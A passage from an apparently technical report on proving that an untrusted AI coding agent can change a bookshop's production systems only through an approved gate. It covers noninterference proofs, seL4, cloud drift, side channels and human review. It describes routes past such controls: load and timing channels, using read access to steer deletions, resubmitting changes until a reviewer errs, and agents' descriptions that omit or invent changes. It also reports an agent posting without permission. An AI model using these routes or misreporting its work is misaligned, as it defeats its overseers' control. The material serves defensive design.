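The method still excludes observable choices, so the model that allows any approved build would fail at the outset. It also ignores timing, and people have to write much of the proof by hand. Sun and colleagues spent four weeks on the message system in ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, where the implementation had 260 lines and the simulation proof had 848. They spent three weeks on a sealed-bid auction, where the implementation had 202 lines and the proof had 620. They judged the additional work over ordinary refinement to be small. In the multicore version of the aircraft standard, they found two flaws already known from the single-core version. One let a program guess the number of another program's communication port and manipulate that port. The other let a receiver signal to a sender by filling or emptying a queue.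 The repair for the second flaw, silently discarding messages when the queue is full, made the system more secure but less reliable.

Engineers also refine a design by splitting a component into parts. *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) proves that this is safe under five definitions of noninterference, including the original purge, the intransitive purge, TA-security and TO-security. Every component must have at least one part, and the detailed policy may contain u → v only if the original policy contains r(u) → r(v), where r(u) is the component that part u belongs to. The bookshop might split the deployer's domain into a downloader, an installer and the website. If the system obeys a detailed policy with no arrow from the agent to any of these three, it also obeys the original policy. The store-by-store check carries over in the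 same way.

The paradox does not arise here because van der Meyden's systems are deterministic and every party can always act. Refinement leaves no open choices to settle and only adds finer boundaries. But an engineer has to build such a system first, and the theory does not cover timing, scheduling or probability.

Van der Meyden also proves that a system that satisfies either of the two purge definitions or TA-security still does so when parties observe less. But it can lose TO-security, which requires an intermediary to have seen whatever it passes on. If the bookshop's review tool starts to hide generated files, the pipeline may lose TO-security even though nobody has gained any access.

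### The seL4 proof

The best example of a proof that covers the running code is the one for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. seL4 can divide a computer into partitions that communicate only through channels set up at the start. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) used the Isabelle proof assistant to prove that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C enforce a chosen information-flow policy.

They proved nonleakage, a variant of intransitive noninterference. It compares two reachable states of the system from the point of view of a partition p. If the states agree on the scheduler's data and on every partition that the policy allows to influence p during the next n steps, directly or through intermediaries, then p must be the same in both after those n steps. Unlike the purge definitions, nonleakage allows code in p to detect that other partitions have run. This is acceptable because the schedule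 is fixed and need not be secret from any partition.

The bookshop could put the agent, the gate and production in separate partitions, with a policy that allows information to flow only from the agent to the gate and from the gate to production. The theorem would then guarantee that the agent's partition can influence production's only through the gate. It would not cover what the program inside the gate does, which would need a separate proof.

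Murray and colleagues proved nonleakage for an abstract specification of 4,970 lines and transferred the result to the C code with an existing refinement proof, which had taken about 25 person-years. Because of the refinement paradox, they first had to remove from the specification every open choice that a user's program could observe. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, and the information-flow proof itself took 26. Some of these choices were potential leaks, because the kernel had made them using parts of its memory that the specification left out.

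The proof also exposed a channel that the developers had not considered. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so the effect of deleting a capability in one partition can depend on what other partitions hold. Murray and colleagues solved this by requiring a spare copy of every cross-partition capability to be kept where no partition can reach it. They also required all interrupts except the timer's to be off. The theorem applies only to systems set up this way, in which communication channels between partitions can never be removed.

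Some assumptions have changed since, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | In 2013 | Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler and linker | Trusted | Not trusted on architectures where a tool verifies the binary |
| Assembly code | About 450 lines trusted | About 340 lines trusted on ARM, similar elsewhere |
| Code that starts the kernel | Trusted | About 1,200 lines trusted |
| Hardware | Trusted | Trusted, including the management of caches |
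| Devices that write directly to memory | Disabled | Absent or well-behaved, which means verifying their drivers |

The information-flow proof does not cover timing channels, which the next section discusses. A separate integrity proof shows that a running program can change only what its capabilities authorize, and this proof does not need the assumption about side channels.

### Where a cloud pipeline departs from its model

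The bookshop's repository platform, build service and hosting company give its engineer no comparable code to verify. She has to infer their behavior from documentation and tests, and the companies can change it after she has finished.

Her model may omit a component. Hossen's study of approved files suggests how hard it is to make a complete list. He drew up candidate lists of the files behind 30 approved files and then checked every reference. Only eight lists were correct. He corrected 12 and excluded ten, seven of them because he could not complete the list. He was listing only files in a repository, which anyone can search. The bookshop's model must also include build machines, package registries, other people's workflow steps, secrets and the state of the cloud, all of which his definition leaves out. The cloud provider's log of changes can reveal some omissions, because it may show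 accounts that are missing from the model, but it won't show an account that has never used its permissions.

The model may also include a rule that the platform applies differently. On GitHub, an environment is a deployment target, such as production, with its own secrets, and a branch rule limits which branches may deploy to it. An engineer would naturally model this rule as "only code from the main branch may deploy". But a proposed change involves several branches: the one with the change, the one it would merge into, and the one that supplies the workflow. If the platform tests a branch other than the one whose code runs, a model checker can prove the gate correct while the agent's code runs with production's secrets.

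GitHub corrected problems of this kind on December 8, 2025. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), edge cases on user-controlled branches could run user-supplied code, or run it with an environment's secrets. GitHub said the new behavior aligns the environment check with the workflow code that executes. For one type of event, GitHub also began taking the workflow file only from the default branch. Previously it could use an outdated, vulnerable copy on another branch, which a model of the main branch alone would not have covered.

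The platform changed again in June 2026, when GitHub (2026) released version 7 of the standard step for fetching code. The new version blocks common ways of bringing unreviewed outside code into a workflow that has the repository's credentials. Both changes made workflows safer, but whether a given workflow is safe now depends on the date and the version of that step, so the model has to record both. The shop can also test the model every day by attempting forbidden deployments with a harmless build. If one succeeds, the model is wrong, but a refusal confirms the rule only for the kind of event the shop tried.

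### Drift after verification

The infrastructure can also change after a correct proof. Engineers call it drift when live cloud resources no longer match the text files from which a tool such as Terraform created them. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers often bypass the files for good reasons, such as fixing an outage quickly, testing a performance setting or switching on extra logging.

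Terraform detects changes to resources it manages but not new resources created outside it. If a bookshop engineer uses the hosting company's website to create a second account that can deploy, Terraform's comparison shows no difference. Terraform can also undo a repair. If an engineer revokes the agent's access by hand during an incident and nobody updates the Terraform files, the next run restores it.

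Yang and colleagues built NSync, which reads the cloud provider's log of API calls, uses a language model to infer what someone changed, and updates the text files to match. They tested it on 372 artificial cases of drift in five real projects. NSync produced a correct update within three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for a standard Claude agent. On the first attempt the figures were 80% and 49%. However, NSync treats the change as legitimate, which is unsafe for an approval gate because a permission that the agent gained improperly would become part of the official description. The shop should treat each update as a proposal and repeat the proof before accepting it.

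A drift check can fail because its own tools return wrong answers. An empty list of permissions, for example, may mean that the agent has none or that the query failed. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by making two different tool calls before it draws a conclusion about any property. On a benchmark of faults in cloud services, using the open model gpt-oss:120b, RIVA completed 50.0% of tasks when some tools silently returned nothing, while a standard agent completed 27.3%. With working tools, the figures were 43.8% and 28.0%. The results show that a second, independent query can help substantially, but RIVA still fell far short of the reliability a proof needs. A stronger model would probably do better.

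Most drift is harmless, and engineers who receive too many alerts may miss an important one. *tfdrift* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) uses fixed rules to sort changes into four levels of severity. In a test environment with 62 deliberate changes, reporting only the top two levels cut alerts from 62 to 17. It kept seven of the eight security changes, or 87.5%, although the paper gives the figure as 94%. The missed change was to the software version that runs a cloud function. One missed change can open a path around the gate, so engineers can use a filter like this to choose what to read first, but not to choose which changes the proof may ignore. Scans can also fail to run. In the test, they failed at first in 80% of workspaces because settings files were missing, and still failed in 15% after Bhagvanthakur automated the search for these files. A failed scan must count as unknown rather than clean.

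### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

Verified code can still have faults where it meets other software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers found the bugs through code review and testing, and many had serious consequences, such as crashed servers.

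The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the study's finding that more than eight months of searching found none in the verified protocols. The proofs therefore worked for the parts they covered. The bookshop's shim might be the code that fetches approvals from the repository platform and passes them to a verified deployer. If that code treats a timeout as an approval, the deployer will install an unapproved build while still meeting its specification.

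A specification can also require too little. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the same paper, gives the example of a specification that leaves open whether a request may take effect more than once. A deployer that meets such a specification could use one approval for two deployments. If a specification contradicts itself, anything can be proved from it. Jaeger and Hardin show that most tools for the B method will report "100% proven" for a specification that requires one number to be both 0 and 1. The engineer can guard against this by checking that the model allows at least one approved change to reach production.

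*Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a more recent post by the testing company Antithesis, describes a related gap. Raft is a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across servers. It has a formal specification, but programmers write the implementations by hand, and the specification does not cover everything a real system needs. Unlike the three systems in the 2017 study, these implementations have no proofs about their code, and release pipelines usually don't either.

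### Three ways to narrow the gap

An engineer can generate the infrastructure from the model. If one description produces both the permission graph and the Terraform files, nobody can update one and forget the other. The generator then becomes part of the trusted base, and the platform may still interpret the generated rules in an unexpected way. Generation also doesn't prevent drift unless the team blocks every other way to change the infrastructure, which is hard to do during an outage.

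The shop can instead extract the graph from the live system and repeat the proof continuously. This catches drift and some omissions, but only after they occur. With a check every ten minutes, a new path could stay open for almost ten minutes, far longer than the PocketOS deletion took. Frequent scans of a whole cloud account also require constant API calls and can exceed the provider's limits, as Yang and colleagues note. Reading the provider's change log is faster, but the shop still learns of a bad permission only after someone has granted it. To prevent the path from opening, the shop has to check each change before it takes effect.

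The third option is to make a smaller claim, that only one component can change production and that it acts only on valid approvals. Reviewers sign the digest of each build with their own keys, and the component verifies the signatures itself. An unapproved build would then not be installed even if the repository platform misapplied its branch rules or the build service sent the wrong file. The component might need only a few hundred lines of code. Sun and colleagues spent four weeks on 260 lines, a more encouraging precedent than the 25 person-years spent on seL4, although they verified models written in their own language rather than deployed code.

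For the bookshop, the third option is the most realistic, with live checks for the remaining assumptions. The deployed component must be the version that the engineer verified. It must also be the only holder of the deploy credential, which a policy analyzer can help to confirm, and every store that production reads must be behind it. The trusted base still includes the hosting company's own software, which no customer can verify.

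## Side channels and influence the model does not represent

Even if the bookshop verifies its release component and puts every store behind it, the agent's tests could still slow the website down when both run on the same servers. The engineer's model has no variable for server load, so a proof about the model does not cover what happens when the servers are overloaded.

### Lampson's confinement problem

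Researchers first studied such gaps as ways to steal secrets. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a service program that someone else owns. The confinement problem is to stop the service from passing the data to that owner.

The service can still leak data to its owner when messages and shared files are blocked. On some computers, a program can't open a file for reading while another program is writing to it. The service can therefore signal a bit by keeping a file open for writing or closing it, and the owner's program receives the bit by trying to open the file. The service can also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use while the owner's program measures how fast the computer runs. This channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send data through it reliably as long as the effect is not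 zero.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for routes that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the computer. Later authors use it more broadly and classify channels by how they work:

- In a storage channel, one party changes something that the computer stores, and another party detects the change. The open file is an example.
- In a timing channel, the information is in when something happens or how long it takes.
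- In a resource channel, one party uses up something that both share, such as processor time, memory or a quota, and the other has to wait or gets an error.

These classes overlap. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier argument that storage and timing channels differ more in how attackers exploit them than in anything fundamental. The paper calls a channel a side channel if an attacker can use it without help from the program that holds the secret.

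Fine's *Defining Noninterference in the Temporal Logic of Actions* describes a storage channel that needs only read permission. Reading a file on a Unix system updates its recorded access time. Suppose a nightly job at the bookshop removes cover images that nobody has read for 90 days. An agent with read-only access to the images can then decide which ones stay on the website by choosing which to read, although the permission graph has no arrow that lets it write there.

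### When production reacts

A proof of secrecy has to assume a determined listener, because a secret can leak to anyone who measures carefully enough. At the approval gate, the agent is the sender and production is the receiver, but production does not search for hidden signals. If the agent's tests delay the website by a few microseconds, the customer still pays the same price unless production code acts on the delay. Many channels that would invalidate a proof of secrecy are therefore harmless here.

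However, ordinary software often reacts to load and delay by design. If the agent's tests share servers with the website, a large test run could have any of these effects:

| Component | What it does | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduler | Postpones less urgent jobs when the servers are busy | Approved delivery rates go live hours late |
| Autoscaler | Starts more servers when the average load rises | The new servers take up all the database connections, and the checkout fails |
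| Retry after a timeout | Sends a payment again if no answer arrives within two seconds | The customer pays twice |

The agent does not have to intend any of this. Each component turns load or delay into a decision, so the engineer can look for code that uses timeouts, deadlines, quotas or measurements of load. She can then add "server load" to the store-by-store check. Because the agent can change server load and the autoscaler can read it, the policy would need an arrow from the agent to production, which it does not have.

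She has to repeat this search after each approved change, because the agent can propose a new reaction. For example, it might propose that the website use a standard delivery rate whenever the rates table responds slowly. A reviewer could reasonably approve this as a precaution, and the agent could then switch the shop to the standard rate by slowing down the database.

The late delivery rates contain nothing that the agent wrote. Clarkson and Schneider distinguish contamination, in which untrusted information reaches trusted outputs, from suppression, in which outputs lose information they should contain. Contamination is the counterpart of leaking secrets, but suppression has no counterpart in secrecy. An engineer who borrows a method from secrecy research may therefore overlook an agent that only withholds information.

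Approved content can also carry a hidden signal. Lampson's service could encode data in its bill, which the service's owner was entitled to see. Published experiments have found that an AI model trained on data generated by another model can pick up that model's traits, even when the data's visible meaning is unrelated to them. If a reviewer approves the agent's book descriptions for retraining, the descriptions may therefore pass on traits that no one can see in them.

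### Two meanings of integrity

Whether a proof needs assumptions about side channels depends on the property it proves. The weaker property is that the agent cannot write to protected objects. In the notation of the section on noninterference, this means that each protected object has the same content in step(s, a) as in s, for every state s and every agent action a. The stronger property, noninterference, is that production behaves the same whatever the agent does, apart from approved changes.

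| Event | Agent cannot write to production's stores | Production behaves the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent writes €32.00 into the live rates | Violated | Violated |
| The agent requests a rollback, and the deployer carries it out | Holds | Violated |
| The agent's tests cause a timeout, and a customer pays twice | Holds | Violated |
| The agent's tests make pages load 10 milliseconds later | Holds | Violated only if speed counts as behavior |

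The weaker claim needs fewer assumptions. It is Rushby's local respect condition, with production's view defined as the contents of the protected objects. Noninterference also requires output consistency, so the view must include everything that determines what production does. If server load can cause a double payment, the view must include server load, and local respect then fails because the agent can change the load. If the model omits server load, the proof may succeed, but its conclusion doesn't cover the double payment. The side-channel assumption is that the model omits nothing that the agent can change and that affects what production does.

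The proofs about the seL4 kernel follow the same division. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved the weaker claim, which they describe as an upper bound on write operations. An engineer can use this bound to limit what a Linux system can change, without having to examine its millions of lines of code. The same would apply to an agent.

seL4's published assumptions attach the side-channel assumption to the confidentiality proof only. They also concede that the hardware model is known to omit some channels, including timing channels, so that proof covers only the storage channels inside the kernel.

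The word "confidentiality" could mislead the bookshop's engineer. If she uses the information-flow theorem from the previous section to show that the agent's partition can influence production only through the gate, she is making an integrity claim. That claim still depends on the side-channel assumption, because the theorem is part of the confidentiality proof.

Murray and colleagues describe two ways this assumption could fail. Someone might move the kernel to a processor with extra registers and forget to clear them between partitions. The proof could still hold, although one partition could leave a value in those registers for the next. A partition can also make a system call just before its time runs out. The kernel may not switch partitions until it has handled the call, so the next partition starts late. If production runs after the agent, the agent can delay it.

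The kernel could prevent this delay by refusing calls near the end of a partition's time, but the engineer would need a reliable bound on how long a call can take. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) are redoing the timing analysis for the current kernel on RISC-V, an open processor architecture, but still use placeholder values for instruction times.

The weaker claim also depends on the hardware working correctly, because the seL4 proofs assume that it does. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads its own memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring memory. Rowhammer is not a side channel, but it would let an agent change a protected object without permission.

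### What time protection has added

The seL4 proofs leave out timing channels because they have no concept of time, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges. *Time Protection* (2018) had already proposed that an operating system should separate programs in time as well as in memory. Processors keep recently used data in caches, so how fast a program runs depends partly on what ran before it. Time protection removes this dependence in three steps:

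1. The operating system resets the caches and other temporary state inside the processor core whenever it switches partitions.
2. It gives each partition its own share of the larger caches outside the core.
3. It makes every switch last as long as the slowest possible one, because the time a reset takes could itself carry information.

In tests on Arm and x86 processors, this added little overhead and closed most of the channels, but both kinds of processor had some internal state that the operating system could not reset. Other researchers then added an instruction called fence.t to an open-source RISC-V processor. According to Buckley and colleagues, it closes all known channels of this kind on that processor and increases the silicon area by 0.4%. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind this work, still describes complete protection as impossible on present hardware on its project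 page, *Time Protection*.

Proof is difficult because manufacturers do not specify the exact order in which a processor accesses memory. Buckley and colleagues instead track all the addresses a partition might touch. If these all stay within the partition's own share of memory, their argument holds for any order of access. The argument applies only to a single processor core and to partitions that never communicate.

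The proof for seL4 itself is unfinished. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) reports that the first approach left more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs. The team has replaced it with a simpler invariant, which it is still proving. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) says the result will also rely entirely on a new contract between hardware and software.

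The bookshop can't use partitions that never communicate, because the agent has to send its changes to the gate. Sison's team is building one-way channels but has not yet verified them. When the receiver reads shared memory, it can change the contents of the cache, and the sender may detect the difference in speed. Copying the data between separate areas of memory prevents this but adds about 19% to 34% overhead per page of memory. This backward signal matters less for an approval gate than for secrecy, because it would let the agent learn something about the gate but not affect production.

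### Limiting the influence that remains

Lampson's solution was masking, in which the customer specifies how the service may appear from outside and the operating system enforces that specification. To do this, the system might slow the service down or add unnecessary disk activity. Because enforcement could take substantial resources, he suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative. Fine considered covert channels usually unavoidable and proposed proving noninterference with stated exceptions. For example, the bookshop could prove that the agent can delay an approved change by up to an hour but has no other unapproved influence.

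The earlier limit of log₂ k bits for a setting with k allowed values also applies to timing. If the agent writes one delivery rate a week and it takes effect within the minute, the choice of minute can carry up to 13.3 bits, since a week has 10,080 minutes. That is more than the 9.8 bits the rate itself can carry. The shop can remove these extra bits by always applying new rates at nine o'clock on Monday.

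An autoscaler that can choose anywhere from two to ten servers every five minutes has nine options, which is about 3.2 bits per decision, or up to 913 bits a day. This figure limits how much a spy who decodes every change could learn, but it is a poor guide to what the agent can do to production, where a single timeout can cause a double payment. Testing the website with every permitted number of servers would be more useful. The shop can also give each payment a unique number, so the payment provider ignores a repeated request. The agent could still cause a timeout, but the customer would pay only once.

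A fixed schedule limits influence through processor time. If the agent's tests always get 20% of the time and the website 80%, the agent cannot slow the website by running more tests. However, the website cannot use the agent's share on a busy day, even when the agent is idle. Lending it the idle time would break strict noninterference, because the website's speed would again depend on the agent. A shop that cares only about a minimum speed could accept this, since the website would always get at least 80% of the time.

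Separate hardware removes more of the shared resources. Aircraft makers traditionally gave the autopilot, flight management and other functions their own computers, so a fault in one was unlikely to spread. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) lists the drawbacks, including added weight and the need for more space, power, cooling and maintenance. A large airliner could have as many as 50 processors for its major functions. Sharing a computer avoids much of this, but a faulty function could then take all the processor time or corrupt another function's memory. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* adapts mathematical methods from computer security to specify safe sharing, although the concern in an aircraft is one function influencing another rather than secrecy.

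The bookshop could pay for dedicated machines to run the agent and its tests. The tests would then stop competing with the website for processor time, but the agent and production might still share a network, a repository platform and a build service. If the agent fills the build queue with tests, an approved security fix has to wait. The shop can prevent that delay by reserving one build machine for approved changes.

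## People who approve or relay the agent's output

The formal models in the earlier sections treat every approval as trustworthy, however poor the review. They also treat commands that an engineer types herself as trustworthy, even if she copied them from the agent. Evidence about how people work with agents casts doubt on both assumptions.

### How often people say yes

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user for approval before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern routine commands.

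In a more informative experiment, described in the later post, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live website. Also, Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

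A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so many users aren't asked for approval at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do to the user's files. Such prompts are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in deployed systems show a raw command on a single line.

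At an approval gate, people usually have to decide on a whole change, and they reject larger proposals more often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) collected 11,048 closed pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had submitted to popular projects. Maintainers had merged 6,774 (61%). But a rejection doesn't always mean a reviewer found a fault. Studies summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) attribute most rejections to abandoned reviews, duplicates, and failed builds or tests.

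### What review records show

AIDev, a dataset drawn from GitHub, is the largest collection of agents' pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 33,596 of them and found no recorded review for 61%. AI reviewers alone reviewed most of the rest, and a person took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

That figure reflects the projects more than how people treat agents. In projects where the researchers could compare the two, people took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by humans. But 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Most of the other comments counted as human review, a category that includes remarks as brief as "lgtm" (looks good to me). Even when a pull request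 has no review, the person who started the agent may have read its code before submitting it.

The person who approves or relays an agent's output may be the only one who reviews it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests produced by a person and an AI tool together received no review or comment from anyone else.

Reviewers also have more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving without comment. Yet AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to merge, so reviewers did not simply approve them without checking.

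*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, on both AI-written and other code. People may be reading less carefully, or automatic reviewers may now catch the small problems people used to mention. But in a survey of 2,590 people, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that using AI for review eliminated the difficulty of keeping up with the volume of reviews.

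### What a better request can change

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers decide better when they see more context. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

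Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. In the table, the second and third interfaces each add to the one above. The fourth rearranges the facts shown in the third, linking the relevant earlier steps and stating their combined effect.

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
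| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they knew their task was to judge requests and had only 12 to consider. The statement of the combined effect also has to be correct, and in a separate test the monitor that supplies it detected 89.2% of violations.

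An automatic check can also screen requests before a person sees them. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. People refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so human review added very little. The check did worse in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. It missed 17% of them, mostly because it misjudged what the user had consented to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. At the bookshop, adding a check that can only refuse changes would not affect the proof, because it would not open a path to production. If the check could also approve changes, it would be an automatic gate.

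### When the agent describes its own change

Reviewers often start with a description that the agent wrote. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests and found a clear mismatch in 406, or 1.7%. The true share may be higher, because the paper's scoring method found only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample.

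The researchers also sorted 432 partly or clearly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. Omissions are more dangerous at an approval gate because a reviewer who trusts the description won't look for the missing changes.

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the clearly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The first figure is low largely because of one agent, GitHub Copilot, which produced more than half of the mismatches and had only eight of its 234 merged. Maintainers merged 107 of the 172 mismatches (62%) from the other four agents, so the overall figures are weak evidence that reviewers usually notice a mismatch.

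Most descriptions appear accurate when checked with these methods. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match their code, with similarity scores slightly above those for human-written pull requests. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents describe single commits better than people do, but people are better at summarizing a whole pull request, which is what a reviewer has to approve. Neither comparison covers agents that try to mislead, a possibility that a proof about an untrusted agent has to allow for.

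A true description can also give false reassurance. In Hossen's experiment, the two approval records that left out every Terraform file came with summaries that correctly described the workflow as using Terraform.

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automatic check so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. The check performed worse when the developers included those messages and the results of tool calls. Human reviewers may also be persuaded by the agent, so the bookshop's review tool should compute the list of changed files and settings itself and display it above the agent's description. SLSA's rule that the tool must present a change clearly allows this but doesn't require it.

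### A hundred tries

Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a bad change 1% of the time, and the agent submits bad changes until one passes. If p is the chance of a wrong approval and n is the number of tries, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The agent doesn't have to be malicious to keep trying. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies permission.

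| Chance of a wrong approval per review | 3 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

The formula assumes independence, meaning that the chance of error is the same at every review, whatever happened before. Real reviews can be safer. A reviewer who has rejected a change 40 times will probably recognize it the next time. Errors may also come from fixed blind spots. If a reviewer always misses one of 100 kinds of flaw and always catches the rest, the average error is 1%, but submitting the same flaw 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success.

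Fatigue makes wrong approvals more likely. If the error rate is 1% for the first 50 reviews and 3% for the next 50, the chance of at least one wrong approval across all 100 is 87%. Reviewers' comments can also help the agent disguise a flaw, even unintentionally. If each attempt goes to a different reviewer, nobody sees the pattern.

If the shop limits resubmissions by closing a task after three rejections, the chance in the example falls to 3%. Claude Code similarly goes back to asking the user after its automatic check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. A resubmission limit has to count attempts at the same task, not identical files, because changing one character produces a new digest. It also has to include attempts from every agent account, and each reviewer should see the earlier rejections.

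Such a limit doesn't help with ordinary volume. If the agent proposes 50 different changes a week and 1% have a serious flaw, the reviewer sees 26 seriously flawed changes a year and has a 23% chance of approving at least one. A second reviewer would reduce that chance to about 0.3% at best, if the two reviewers' errors were independent. The proof holds in all these cases because someone approved the change.

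### Advice from outside the gate

Some people can change production without going through the gate. Suppose the bookshop's nightly stock import fails, and an engineer asks the agent why. The agent recommends raising the limit on database connections, and she types the command into the production database. The agent wrote nothing to production, and the log shows an authorized engineer changing a setting.

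Noninterference does not detect this influence. The definition compares the full run with one that omits the agent's advice but keeps the engineer's command. Production has the same connection limit in both, so the system passes. The engineer would not have typed the command without the advice, but the definition treats each person's actions as given, even when they are responses to what that person read. Adding an arrow from the agent to the engineer doesn't help, because the policy would then permit the agent to influence production through her.

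Two large companies reported incidents of this kind in 2026. At Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's retail site had an outage. Amazon attributed the outage to user error and said no AI-written code was involved. According to Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, an internal document about a series of incidents first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for.

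The Information reported that an engineer at Meta used an agent to analyze a colleague's question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee who acted on the advice exposed company and user data to unauthorized employees for more than two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. A spokesperson quoted by Futurism said, accurately, that the agent had done nothing except answer a question. A permission graph would therefore have shown no path from the agent to the data.

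The safest level of *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, is "assist", where the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them. The user controls every change, but there is no separate record that anyone reviewed the agent's proposal.

The bookshop could keep the low integrity label on anything an engineer copies from the agent, so that the production terminal refuses a pasted command until a reviewer approves it. But the label disappears if she retypes the command or chooses her own value after reading the agent's advice. To catch those cases, the shop would have to lower her own label whenever she reads the agent's output, as in Biba's low-water mark policy, and that would soon bar her from production.

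An organization could require a second person to approve every production change, including those that engineers write themselves. Nobody would then need to know whether an idea came from the agent. Amazon described mandatory peer review for production access as one of its safeguards after an incident at its cloud business, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). This requirement slows repairs during an outage and adds work for reviewers who are already short of time. The second person may also ask the same agent for advice.

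The easiest option is to state that the proof covers every path except changes that people make with their own production access. This is honest, but if ten engineers have such access and consult the agent every day, the excluded path may matter more than the covered ones. The best choice for the bookshop is to require approval for all production changes and state the limit for emergency overrides. Labels on pasted text can serve as a warning but not as part of the proof.

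### What an imperfect reviewer still provides

Accountability is one reason to keep a human gate despite these error rates. A named person has agreed to each change, can explain the decision, and has the authority to refuse. This works only if the company gives reviewers enough time, since otherwise they are only there to take the blame.

The gate also makes it possible to trace who was responsible for a change. In the agent system of Kravchenko and colleagues, the log links every exception to a decision, and nothing the model writes can forge that decision. With similar records, the bookshop could find and recheck every change a careless reviewer approved. The shop should also record the agent's part, including any advice an engineer followed, or the agent's mistakes will appear in the log as hers alone.

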